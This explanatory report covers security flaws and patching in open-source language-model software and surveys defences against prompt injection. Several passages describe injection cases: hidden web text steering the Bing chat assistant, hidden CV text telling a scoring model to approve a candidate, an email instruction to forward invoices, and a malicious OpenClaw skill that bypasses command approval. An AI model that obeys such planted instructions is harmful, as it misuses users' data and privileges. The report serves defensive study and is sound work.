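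The researchers gave the posts and issues 521 CWE labels. Access problems, such as weak logins and excessive permissions, account for 35% of them, exposure of private data for 18% and injection for 17%. The reported flaws are unconfirmed. A Reddit post may leave out the configuration that caused the problem, and some people seem to have been repeating warnings they had read elsewhere.

Many of these concerns would never become advisories. Under OpenClaw's one-operator rule, a gateway that its owner has opened to the internet may be working as the developers intended. User reports can still lead to software changes. In one GitHub issue, users had trouble seeing which actions the agent wanted to take before it took them, and the fix added a screen that lists pending actions and asks for approval.

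Akhond and colleagues extracted 543 suggestions that users gave each other in 315 comments under the Reddit posts. The most common, at 27%, was to limit the agent's access, for example by giving it a GitHub login that can only propose changes. Another 17% were to isolate the agent in a container or on a separate machine, and 14% were to use logging and monitoring. The rest covered checking skills before installing them, protecting passwords, requiring approval for risky actions and keeping the gateway off the public internet.

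This is sensible advice, but the study does not show how many people followed it. Someone who recommends a container on Reddit may not use one, and readers who agree may never set one up. The advice does show that users were trying to add protections that OpenClaw did not provide by default, or that they did not know it had.

The researchers describe their counts as minimums, and the true number of relevant posts could be considerably higher. They found no relevant posts among 200 that both models had rejected, and smaller checks also found no misses. But the models rejected well over 20,000 posts, so samples of this size could easily miss a hundred relevant ones, which is a lot compared with the 162 counted.

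### Do many eyes find flaws?

The best-known argument for open review comes from *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay by the programmer Eric Raymond. He wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," and called this Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. Raymond argued that with enough testers and developers, someone will soon pin down each problem and the fix will be obvious to somebody.

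This argument is most convincing for bugs that interfere with normal use. If a program crashes whenever someone opens a large file, users will notice and complain, but a security flaw may cause honest users no trouble. OpenClaw's name check let in everyone the operator had listed and failed only when a stranger took one of their names, so thousands of people could have used it every day without noticing the flaw.

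Whether open review finds security flaws depends partly on who reviews the code. A project can have many users, fewer contributors who change its code, and very few people with the skill and time to look for security flaws. Its star count is at best a measure of how many users it has, since people can star a project without running it.

The Alpha-Omega audit is good evidence that popularity does not lead to review. The 25 projects had between 1,900 and 172,000 stars. Korczynski and Korczynski found that 16 had no security policy and 19 ran no static analysis for security. None had consistently reviewed all of its pull requests (proposed code changes) over a long period.

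The audit's standard for good review was approval by two maintainers who did not write the change, which a project with one or two volunteers cannot meet. But many of the projects had also merged changes that nobody except the author had reviewed. The audit ended in early 2025, and some of these projects may have improved since.

Twelve of the 25 had no CVE from the previous two years. The auditors looked for signs of security work on these 12 and found none. This is only a correlation in a small group, but it supports the suspicion that a clean record often means a lack of attention.

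More contributors do not guarantee safer code. In 2009, Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams tested Linus's law on the Linux kernel in a release of Red Hat Enterprise Linux. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to have had a vulnerability as files that fewer developers had changed. The extra developers did not necessarily cause the flaws, since large, important files need more changes, offer more places for mistakes, and probably get more attention from attackers and researchers. Still, if the simplest version of Linus's law were true, the files with the most developers should not do so much worse.

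OpenClaw shows how contributors can mistake a flaw for a feature. Its Telegram code came with an automated test confirming that a sender with a listed username could get through. The test passed, so anyone reading it would have concluded that the behaviour was correct. When the maintainers fixed the flaw, they reversed the test, so it now confirms that OpenClaw blocks such a sender. Another reader would have helped only by asking whether a stranger could take the username.

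Qualified reviewers eventually arrived and found hundreds of flaws in a few months. Open code surely made this easier, since they could read it without asking permission and compare each fix with the earlier code. But they found many of these flaws after release. The Nextcloud Talk mistake, for example, was in several releases before anyone fixed it. This evidence supports Linus's law more as a claim about what happens once a project attracts experts than as a reason to trust new code.

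OpenClaw's high count reflects both weak code and heavy scrutiny. Before the fix, for example, the sandbox passed its settings to Docker, the program that runs the containers, without checking whether they would let a tool escape. The maintainers' fix added 691 lines and removed only six, which suggests that the protection had been missing rather than faulty. About a third of the advisories in OpenClawBench are also rated high or critical.

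But few projects receive a coordinated audit within months of their first release, or have so many researchers looking for flaws. One mistake could also produce many advisories, as the name checks did, so 602 advisories do not represent 602 separate errors. A similar agent with five advisories is not necessarily safer than OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues mention two similar agents, Nanobot and PicoClaw, but tested neither.

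The number of people who find flaws is growing quickly, at least in open-source and commercial software as a whole. According to Lbath and colleagues, CVE records credited 10,326 different finders between January and October 2026, compared with 3,987 in the same months of 2025. People or organisations with no earlier credit received 70% of the credits in 2026. Their share had been falling since 2022, to 51% in 2025. Only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder, so the real number is probably higher.

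Lbath and colleagues think that capable AI systems have let people without a track record do this work. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the records rarely show which tools a finder used. A CVE credit is much better evidence of useful scrutiny than a star, because a person has to find a flaw to receive one.

However, outsiders may not account for most of the growth in CVE records. The number that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, while the number from third parties, such as researchers and bounty programmes, rose 1.6 times. This suggests many organisations are now searching their own code, although whoever issues a record did not necessarily find the flaw.

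These figures do not show how many of the new finders examine language-model-based software, or which projects they choose. A newcomer who wants a first credit has good reason to choose a well-known project, where a finding will attract attention and other people's advisories show where to look. That would bring more reports to projects like OpenClaw, whose maintainers already have many to read, but do little for an MCP server with a few dozen users.

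## How are code patches made, and do they hold?

Once maintainers accept a report, a maintainer or the finder may write the patch, or a language model may draft it for a person to check. A hurried patch often blocks only the attack in the report and leaves the code open to a slightly different one. The maintainers of LlamaIndex and MLflow, two projects whose flaws appear in the older dataset, had to return to flaws they had already patched.

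### From a report to a merged change

The contributor first reproduces the flaw on an unpatched copy of the software, so that testers can later tell whether the patch made a difference. For the negative-number flaw in llama.cpp, that would mean starting a server on a test machine, sending the request from the report and confirming that it corrupts memory.

The next task is to find the cause, which may be some distance from where the program fails. In llama.cpp, the damage happens where the code uses the negative number, but the mistake is that the server accepted it. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) distinguishes a patch that guards the crash site from one that repairs the faulty assumption at its source. A guard at the crash site stops only that crash, while checking the number when the request arrives also protects any other code that uses it.

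Security patches are usually small. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) examined more than 4,000 fixes in 682 open-source projects of all kinds. The median security fix changed seven lines of code, compared with 16 for other bug fixes.

The contributor then adds a regression test, which repeats the attack automatically and fails if the attack works. The test stays with the project, so it should catch any later change that reopens the flaw. The contributor also needs to know that the patch itself stopped the attack. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) checks this in three steps: the attack must work on the original program, fail after the patch, and work again when the patch is removed.

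However, blocking one attack is weak evidence that a patch works. An automated repair system described in *EviRepair* (2026) lists test cases with an expected result for each. The patched program must still build, block the original bad input and variants of it, and handle legitimate requests as before. For llama.cpp, such a list might include several negative numbers, a very large number, and values that users normally send.

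Finally, a reviewer reads the change and looks for ways around it. In EviRepair, the reviewer is another AI agent, which sees the code change and test results but not the author's reasoning, so that the author's assumptions don't influence it. A human reviewer can get some of the same benefit by reading the code before the explanation. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) cites earlier research that found reviewers tend to examine security changes more closely than other changes, because security changes can introduce subtle and severe new flaws.

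### Four kinds of code fix

Most code fixes for the injection and file-access flaws common in these projects take one of four forms or combine several of them.

| Kind of fix | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Block known bad input | The program rejects anything that matches a list of dangerous patterns | Every dangerous input that the list does not cover |
| Allow only known good input | The program accepts only listed values or a strict format | Mistakes in the list, and harmful uses of permitted values |
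| Remove the dangerous function | Developers delete the code or replace it with something less powerful | Other routes to the same operation |
| Isolate the dangerous function | The code runs where it can reach little else | Damage inside the isolated area, and flaws in the barrier |

Blocking bad input is quick and disrupts few users, but it works only if developers anticipate every dangerous input. OpenClaw's command approval system had this problem because the same shell command can be written in many ways.

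Forgetting an entry on a list of permitted input is safer than forgetting one on a list of blocked input. If developers forget to permit a harmless value, a user complains and they add it, but if they forget to block a dangerous one, the first person to notice may be an attacker. The program still has to compare the right thing, which OpenClaw's name check did not do.

Removal is the most complete of the four for the code it removes, since no input can trigger code that no longer exists. But people who used the feature lose it, as OpenClaw's Telegram users would have without the conversion tool. Lbath and colleagues cite a larger example from general software, in which a vendor used a language model to remove a fifth of the code that strangers could reach before logging in to OpenSSH, a remote login program.

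Isolation makes sense for software whose purpose requires a dangerous function, such as an agent that runs commands. Developers accept that hostile code may run, and they limit what it can reach. Chrome's Site Isolation, which separates websites from each other, is among the better-measured examples in general software. It covers 94 reported bugs that let one site bypass its separation from others, and reports of such bugs fell from nine to two in six months. The barrier itself can also have flaws, such as the unchecked sandbox settings in OpenClaw.

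### LlamaIndex: a patch that checked how code looked

LlamaIndex has a component called PandasQueryEngine that answers questions about tables, such as which month had the highest sales. The language model writes a short Python program to find the answer, and LlamaIndex runs it with `exec`, a Python function that runs text as code.

LlamaIndex originally put no limits on what Python code written by the model could do. A hostile prompt could therefore make the model write code that ran system commands, and LlamaIndex would run it with the same access as the rest of the application. This flaw is listed as CVE-2023-39662.

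The first patch left `exec` in place and added a check on the model's code. According to Wang and colleagues, the check blocked code containing certain patterns, such as underscores in variable names. This made some sense because many of Python's internal features have underscores in their names, and well-known ways of escaping a restricted Python environment rely on those names.

The check failed because Python offers many ways to perform the same dangerous operation, and some need no underscore. Someone found a prompt that produced such code, which passed the check and again let an attacker run arbitrary code. The bypass was assigned CVE-2024-3271.

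Adding the new trick to the list would have repeated the mistake of relying on a program's text to recognise whether it was hostile. The programs were written in a general-purpose language, and the attacker could keep rewording the prompt until one got through.

A sound patch would have limited what code written by the model could do. One option was to stop running the model's Python and have the model choose from a short list of table operations, such as filtering, sorting and adding up a column, which LlamaIndex would carry out itself. A hostile prompt could still produce a wrong answer, but no operation on the list would run a command. Users could no longer request calculations the developers had not anticipated.

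The other option was for LlamaIndex to keep running the Python, but to run each program in a separate container with a time limit, a copy of the table, and no passwords or network connection. An attacker could then corrupt the answer, or perhaps read the rest of that table, but would need a second flaw to get out of the container. This would keep the feature flexible but make LlamaIndex slower and harder to install, because a simple Python library would now depend on container software.

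Either design would work the same way however the attacker phrased the prompt. It would also be simpler to review, because checking whether a container has network access is much easier than checking whether a list of forbidden patterns covers every dangerous Python program.

### MLflow: checking one path and using another

MLflow, a platform for managing machine-learning experiments and models, repeatedly had path traversal flaws. It stores each experiment's files in a folder and lets users delete them, so it must check that any file a user asks to delete is in that folder.

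MLflow already had a function, `validate_path_is_safe`, to block file paths that led outside the permitted folder. In CVE-2023-6831, an attacker could bypass it by writing the instruction to leave the folder in the character codes used in web addresses. The function did not detect the coded instruction, and a later step would decode it and delete a file outside the folder.

The developers patched the function, but the new version was also vulnerable (CVE-2024-1560). It decoded paths twice and mishandled characters such as tabs and line breaks, so an attacker could write a path that became dangerous only after the extra processing. As in the first case, the program checked one version of the path and acted on another.

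Wang and colleagues recommend converting the path to its final form and confirming that it lies inside a permitted folder. This works only if MLflow then deletes exactly the path it checked, without decoding it further. The check must also account for links on the disk, because a path that seems to stay in the folder can lead out of it through a link.

### LangChain: a fix that can break programs

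LangChain's fix for CVE-2025-68664 did more than correct the reported mistake, and it had some drawbacks for users. The flaw was in the code that saves LangChain objects as text and rebuilds them later. According to the project's security advisory, LangChain marks its saved objects with a special key, `lc`, but the saving functions did not escape ordinary data that contained the same key. When loading the text, LangChain therefore treated that data as one of its own objects.

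An attacker could reach this code by using prompt injection to put a fake object in a free-form data field of the model's response. If the application then saved and reloaded the response, as some of LangChain's streaming functions did, the fake object could make the application read secrets such as passwords from the server's environment variables, or create objects from a set of packages that LangChain trusted.

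The maintainers fixed the flaw directly by escaping the key when saving, so that the loader treats user data as plain data. They also changed the loader's default settings so that it accepts only core LangChain objects on an approved list, no longer reads secrets from environment variables, and refuses Jinja2 templates, which can run code.

These defaults also protect applications that load text saved by an older version or taken from another source, because better escaping in the new version does not fix that text. According to the advisory, though, the new defaults are breaking changes for some uses. A program that loads its own types of object, or relies on LangChain to fill in its passwords, may stop working after the update until its developer changes the settings.

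OpenSSF advises keeping such changes out of security patches. Here, the maintainers had a good argument for including them, since the next escaping mistake would have been just as serious under the old defaults. The protection still depends on what developers do if the change breaks their programs. They can allow only the few objects the program needs, or allow far more and lose much of the benefit.

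### How often do fixes fail?

The LlamaIndex and MLflow cases are part of a larger count by Wang and colleagues. They studied 529 flaws and, for the 300 that had fixes, read the code changes and the discussions between finders and maintainers. They judged that 24 of the fixes (8%) had failed, and those failures led to 34 further flaws.

| Type of flaw | Failed fixes | Further flaws |
|---|---|---|
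| Path traversal | 11 | 16 |
| Injection | 6 | 9 |
| Addresses or settings controlled from outside | 4 | 6 |
| Faulty authorisation | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Path traversal and injection account for 17 of the 24 failures, perhaps because developers are tempted to fix both by searching text for dangerous patterns. The worst case was a flaw in checking a model's output, where one failed fix led to four more flaws. The study does not give the number of fixes for each type, so it cannot show which is hardest to fix.

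For open-source software in general, Li and Paxson estimate that about 7% of security fixes were incomplete and about 5% introduced new errors. The two studies' rates for failed fixes look almost the same, but their methods differ too much to conclude that language-model-based software is no harder to patch than other software.

Li and Paxson searched each project's history for later commits that mentioned a flaw's CVE number or its original fixing commit. Of 3,094 flaws, 682 had more than one fixing commit. They excluded 242 of these because all the commits came within a day, which suggested that the developers had split one fix into parts. They then read a random sample of 50 from the remaining 440 and found that 26 had an incomplete first fix. Extending that proportion to all 440 gives the estimate that 7% of the 3,094 flaws had an incomplete first fix.

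With a sample of 50, the true figure could be anywhere from about 5% to 9% from sampling error alone. The method also misses incomplete fixes unless a developer returned to them and referred to the earlier work. A bypass with its own CVE number, like the one in LlamaIndex, could go uncounted if the second commit did not mention the first flaw. Wang and colleagues did count such bypasses, and much of their data came from huntr, where finding a way around an old patch could also earn a reward.

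The two studies also differed in how much time they had to detect failed fixes. In Li and Paxson's sample, the typical incomplete fix took half a year to complete. Wang and colleagues' data cover less than two years, so some of the later fixes may have failed after data collection ended. Both failure rates are probably too low, and nobody has measured the two kinds of software with the same method.

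### Applications and the frameworks under them

Some flaws may be slower to patch because of where they are in the software. *Security in the Wild* (Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu, 2025) compares applications built around a language model, such as chat interfaces, with the frameworks that run models for them. It uses 50 GitHub advisories published up to June 2025, 21 from ten applications and 29 from three frameworks. Of the 29 framework advisories, 18 are from vLLM.

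The most common flaw in the applications let an attacker make the server send requests to addresses the attacker chose. Cross-site scripting was the second most common. The frameworks mostly had flaws that could crash the service or let an outsider run code. Several were memory errors, which occur in languages such as C++ that leave memory management to the programmer. A contributor can often fix a web flaw by adding a check where the input arrives, but fixing a memory error in an inference server may require understanding how the program lays out its data.

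Gomez-Rangel and colleagues report a median "time to fix" of 41 days for applications and 398.5 days for frameworks. They count from the release of an affected version to the release of the patched one, so the figures include the time before anyone had found the flaw and do not measure how quickly maintainers responded.

Many of the starting dates are guesses as well. When an advisory listed only the fixed version, the researchers assumed the flaw had existed since the project's first release. They did this for 14 framework flaws but only five application flaws, which may explain part of the gap. The longest period, 2,340 days, must belong to Amazon's SageMaker toolkit, because llama.cpp and vLLM have existed only since 2023.

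Four of the 50 flaws had no patch when the study ended. One was a database injection flaw in RAGFlow, an application that answers questions from documents. Fixing such a flaw can mean rewriting how an application handles data if it builds queries from user text in many places. Two were in AnythingLLM, a chat application. One of these was a set of missing access checks, which the researchers thought might span several parts of the program, although another part of the paper lists this flaw as patched. The other let strangers overload the server, and limiting requests to prevent that can also block legitimate users.

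The fourth flaw was in vLLM, whose maintainers decided not to patch it. They explained that an attacker could use it only in an uncommon setup or in an older version of the program that no longer ran by default. Not patching it was a reasonable use of limited time, provided operators who still use the older version learn of the decision.

### Why passing tests does not prove a patch correct

A test shows what a program does with one input, but a patch has to work for every input an attacker might try, which is usually far more than anyone could test. LlamaIndex's first patch would presumably have passed a test that replayed the original attack, since the developers wrote it to stop code like that.

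Automated repair systems usually check that the patched program builds, that the reported attack no longer works, and that the project's existing tests still pass. *PatchIsland* (2026) calls a patch that meets these conditions "plausible", which is a weaker claim than "correct". A plausible patch might stop an attack by deleting an important function, and the tests would still pass if none of them used that function.

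Agent frameworks make this harder because they often have several routes to the same dangerous operation. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) gives the example of a patch that stops a file-reading tool from leaving its folder but doesn't change the file-writing tool. The regression test passes because it covers only the reported route. The paper therefore distinguishes whether a patch blocks the reported attack from whether the rule it was supposed to enforce now holds everywhere, two questions that advisories tend to merge.

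Developers of well-established software also release incomplete fixes. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists examples from three widely used Python projects. One is PyYAML, which reads configuration files. Its fix for CVE-2020-1747 still left a way for attackers to run code, and the remaining flaw was later recorded as CVE-2020-14343.

Trying to defeat a patch tests it better than replaying the old attack. *P2Patch* (2026) describes an automated system that tries to bypass each patch it accepts. On 101 known flaws in general software written in C, C++ and Java, it bypassed an accepted patch in 41% of runs. The next patch then had to block that bypass too. Compared with a single repair attempt, this raised the final patches' scores on two sets of attacks withheld from the repair process, from 0.781 to 0.847 and from 0.421 to 0.625. Many attacks still worked, and the researchers say their method can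 test patches but cannot prove them complete.

Mathematical proof is possible for some narrow properties of code. Lbath and colleagues mention a vendor that reported using language models to prove that 239 functions in 123 code libraries cannot crash. The proofs apply only to inputs up to a certain size, and they don't rule out other flaws, such as deleting the wrong file. For most patches, maintainers have to rely on tests, a careful reviewer and someone with a reason to look for a bypass.

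### Patches written by language models

Language models now write many patches, which gives reviewers more plausible changes to judge. In an early study, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) tested whether models create new security flaws while fixing bugs, using SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues from popular Python projects. They gave Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, each issue and the files that the human developer had changed. Across about 21,000 issues, its patches added 135 confirmed flaws, while the developers' patches for the same issues added 12.

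That is still fewer than one flaw per 150 issues. The true number may be higher, because the researchers examined a patch only if at least two of three scanners flagged the same file. Most of Llama's flaws came from issues that lacked a code example, a description of the correct behaviour or steps to reproduce the bug. Patches that changed more files also tended to be riskier. Maintainers could use both patterns to decide which model-written patches to read most closely.

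A revised version of the study also tests GPT-5.4 nano, a small commercial model, on a subset of 2,294 issues. The model introduced three flaws and the developers two, too few to tell which introduces more. The study also tested agents built on older Claude models on this subset. One of them, OpenHands, added 44 flaws, 35 of them in three issues. The study measured the code before human review, so it does not show how many of these flaws would have reached users.

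By late 2025, maintainers were accepting patches from much more capable systems. Lbath and colleagues report that Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October of that year. Linux kernel maintainers also merged every fix submitted from PortGPT, an agent that adapts existing fixes to older versions of the kernel, which is easier than working out a new fix.

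The largest patch count comes from Patch the Planet, a programme run by the security firm Trail of Bits and OpenAI. It covers open-source software in general, including the Python language and the download tool cURL. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week the firm opened 64 pull requests across 19 projects and maintainers merged 37 patches. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* later lists 679 patches, of which maintainers had merged 472, or about 70%.

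The other 207 patches were still open, so 69% is not a final acceptance rate. The merged and open patches account for all 679, so either maintainers had not rejected any or the firm excludes rejected patches from its total.

The figure also does not measure how well a language model works alone. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* explains that security engineers review the findings before maintainers see them and help projects develop the patches and tests. One maintainer wrote that the patches needed only minor changes, and several praised the engineers by name or for their expertise. Some maintainers preferred to do the work themselves. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged fixes for all eight problems in a private report within hours of receiving it.

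Who submits a patch can affect whether maintainers accept it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reviews earlier research on pull requests of all kinds. In one large study, an author's history with a project and personal connections to its maintainers improved the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. In another, from 2021, maintainers merged 37% of pull requests from bots and 73% of those from people. A respected security firm that has already spoken to the maintainers would have an advantage over an unknown person using the same model.

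Merging a patch is also weak evidence that it will hold. The same review cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes from coding agents, which found that acceptance was a poor indicator of code quality. OpenAI provides a post-merge measure for Defense Factory, its patching service for partners: developers reversed only 0.53% of the fixes, according to Lbath and colleagues. This is encouraging evidence that the patches rarely break things, but developers are unlikely to reverse an incomplete security fix that seems to work, and the flaw can go unnoticed for months.

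Little of this evidence concerns language-model-based software. *The History Is the Detector* includes 11 findings in OpenAI's Python library for calling its models. An AI agent wrote a patch for each, and all 11 passed the three-part check, run with the patch in place and with it removed. But the agent recorded these results itself, and the researchers did not rerun the checks or ask whether maintainers would accept the patches.

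*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the most relevant test so far, in which coding agents tried to fix flaws where a model's output is part of the attack. It reports that 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal behaviour, but not both. That percentage may refer only to unsuccessful patches, as the detailed figures beside it do, so it is not a reliable estimate of the overall failure rate. The most common failure was a patch that kept the software working but left part of the attack possible.

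Many of these patches repeated LlamaIndex's mistake. The agents checked model-written database queries for particular keywords, or cleaned up web code in one type of message but missed another. In ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, the model's output could deliver a script to the user's browser because the developers had switched off the chat window's built-in cleaning of web code. The agents recognised the problem, but at least one attack in the security tests still worked after their patches.

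## Can prompt injection be patched?

A developer could finish the ChuanhuChatGPT fix by cleaning the web code in every message before it reaches the browser. A hostile document could still make the model write a script, but the script would no longer run. Nobody has found a code change that stops a language model from following instructions in the text it reads. Database developers solved a similar-looking problem, but their solution does not carry over to language models.

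### Why SQL injection has a general fix

Many web applications query their databases in a language called SQL. Applications that build these queries carelessly are open to SQL injection. Suppose a shop lets staff look up orders by surname, and its program pastes the surname into the middle of a query and sends the result to the database. If the text entered as a surname contains SQL, nothing in the query marks which part the programmer wrote, and the database may run the rest as a command.

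A parameterized query keeps instructions separate from data. The program first gives the database a query with a gap for a customer's surname. The database works out the query's structure before it puts the surname in the gap, so it looks only for a customer with that name, whatever characters the name contains. The method doesn't depend on recognising attacks, so it also works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

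A language model's prompt does not separate instructions from data. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents become a single sequence of tokens, from which the model predicts the next token. Developers can put markers around a document, and training can teach a model to ignore instructions between them, but no parser enforces the boundary.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) planted instructions in material that an application would retrieve for somebody else. Most earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In one case, hidden text on a web page influenced the Bing chat assistant in Microsoft's browser when a user had the page open. The researchers compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code, and warned that an email assistant could spread an attack by sending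 it to other people.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns developers against treating the two problems alike. His example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. He thinks developers may never be able to rule out such attacks the way they can rule out SQL injection, because the model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that outsiders may always be able to trick into misusing its privileges. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

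In a later paper, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) draw a more hopeful lesson from the same comparison. They point out that trying to recognise bad input failed to stop SQL injection and cross-site scripting, but separating data from commands worked. Ordinary language lacks the grammar that makes this separation possible in SQL, so they conclude that it has to happen outside the model, in code that decides which actions an agent may take.

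David C also recommends limits of this kind, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the comparison helps developers or misleads them. The comparison helps developers see where a defence belongs. But limits on an agent usually remove something its users wanted, whereas the shop's search page can still do everything it did before once it uses a parameterized query.

### Filters, prompts and retrained models

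An assistant might read a user's email, write replies and manage a calendar. A stranger could send a message with a hidden instruction to forward the user's invoices. Many projects try to stop the model from following such an instruction.

One way to defend against prompt injection is to filter messages before the model sees them. A filter can catch familiar attacks, but it may also block harmless messages, such as a security newsletter that quotes an attack. David C is wary of lists of forbidden phrases, which have the same weakness as LlamaIndex's first patch. Some filters are language models, so a planted instruction may work on them too.

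Developers can also change the prompt by marking where the email begins and ends, telling the model to treat everything inside as data, or repeating the user's request after it. These changes use a few extra tokens and remove no functions. David C accepts that such marking can make an attack harder, though it does not create a real boundary.

A model's developer can train it on examples of planted instructions so that it learns to ignore them. This gives application developers some protection without changes to their own code, but the training can make the model less useful for ordinary work. A new model also protects only the operators who adopt it. A company that hosts its model can replace it for many customers at once, but customers who have chosen a fixed version keep the old one until they switch. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall downloaded copies. The maintainers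 of an agent framework can recommend a newer model in their next release, but operators can ignore the recommendation.

All three methods often do well against a fixed list of attacks. An adaptive test is harder to pass because the attacker sees which attempts fail and revises them. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues ran such tests on twelve published defences. Most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, including filters, marked text, repeated instructions and a retrained model. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier study in which adaptive attacks beat each of eight defences more than half the time.

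Results vary with the model and with how hard the attacker tries. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The most successful fixed attack against each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. That effect is much smaller than the one Nasr and colleagues found, but several defences that had looked strong did worse against adaptive attacks, which succeeded up to 50% of the time.

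Another test suggests that a filter can work when ordinary code checks each reply before the user sees it. For *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave models secrets to protect and built an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. They tried nine defensive set-ups against more than 20,000 attacks in total. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The one that checked replies with ordinary code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

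Checking replies for leaked secrets is easier than filtering incoming text for attacks, because developers can know which secrets an application holds but not every way to phrase an attack. The same check would not stop the email assistant from deleting the inbox if the hidden instruction told it to.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) describes prompt injection as "quite far from solved", even though newer models score close to perfect on some benchmarks. Stronger models are also better at writing attacks. The paper advises against relying on the model's own resistance alone, and the next group of defences follows the same reasoning.

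### Limits on what the agent can do

These defences assume that the hidden instruction will sometimes work, and they try to make sure that little happens when it does.

The simplest defense is to ask the user before each risky action. A user who sees that the assistant is about to send invoices to an unknown address can refuse. But an assistant that keeps asking saves less time. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. An attacker can exploit this by making the request look routine, such as by using an address that resembles that of the user's accountant.

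Removing permissions protects users without relying on anyone's attention. An assistant that only summarises email doesn't need a tool for sending it, and without that tool no prompt can make it forward an invoice. The user does lose automatic replies. David C relays a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an assistant that opened a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger is allowed to do.

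A sandbox can keep a hijacked email assistant away from the rest of the computer, but the assistant still needs the mailbox and a connection to the mail server, so it can still read the invoices. Sandboxes protect more when an agent's work needs few secrets and no network, as in the container design for LlamaIndex.

A program called Progent enforces finer-grained permissions by checking each tool call, including its values, against a set of rules. Progent's developers reported that it reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office and banking tasks with planted attacks. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added an attack on Progent's weakest point, the language model that writes and updates the rules.

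Without Progent, the standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time on average. With Progent, the standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and the adaptive attack 2.6%. But Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The adaptive attack disguised its instruction as a harmless step, which may have fooled the rule-writing model but also made the agent less likely to obey. In one of the three groups of tasks, no attack worked even without a defence, so that group doesn't test whether Progent stops attacks. The researchers also work for LaunchSafe, a security company building its own tools on this approach. They acknowledge that a stronger attack could succeed.

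### Keeping the plan away from untrusted text

A developer can go further and arrange the whole agent so that once a model has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger a harmful action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that follow this principle.

| Design | How it works | What the agent loses | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any task that is not on the list | Trigger the wrong listed action through the user's own request |
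| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads untrusted text | Changes of plan based on what it reads | Alter the content that passes between steps |
| Map-reduce | A separate model with no tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Free-form answers from the documents | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text without tools | Plans that depend on what the text says | Corrupt the information taken from the text |
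| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, and the program handles the untrusted text | Tasks whose steps nobody can write in advance | Alter the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request from the prompt once it has served its purpose | Later replies that depend on the exact request | Influence the steps before the deletion |

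CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses the code-then-execute design. If the user asks the email assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the model writes a short program before it sees the calendar. The program reads the calendar, uses a model without tools to tidy the text, and sends the result to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can change the email's text but not its recipient, because the recipient is already set in the program. CaMeL also labels each piece of data with its origin and permitted readers, and checks those labels whenever the program calls a tool.

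According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. None of the attacks it was built to stop succeeded. But its developers found two ways to leak information indirectly, one of them by causing an error that an attacker could observe. CaMeL was not designed to prevent misleading text, so a poisoned document can still produce a false summary.

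Some useful tasks don't fit any of these designs well. For example, a user may want the assistant to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. This task requires untrusted text to influence an action. CaMeL asks the user to approve such actions, which brings back the problem of tired users approving requests without checking them.

The separation also depends on labelling the right text as untrusted. OpenClaw loads the instruction files of its skills into the prompt as trusted text, although third parties write many of them. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a malicious skill that delivered malware this way without passing through the command approval system, so stricter command rules would not have stopped it.

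### Security warnings in tool descriptions

Developers can also add defences to MCP servers. When a server connects, it gives the model a written description of each tool, which the model uses to choose tools and fill in their input values. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 1,856 tool descriptions from 100 servers and found that only 7% contained any security guidance. In July 2026 they reported the effect of adding it.

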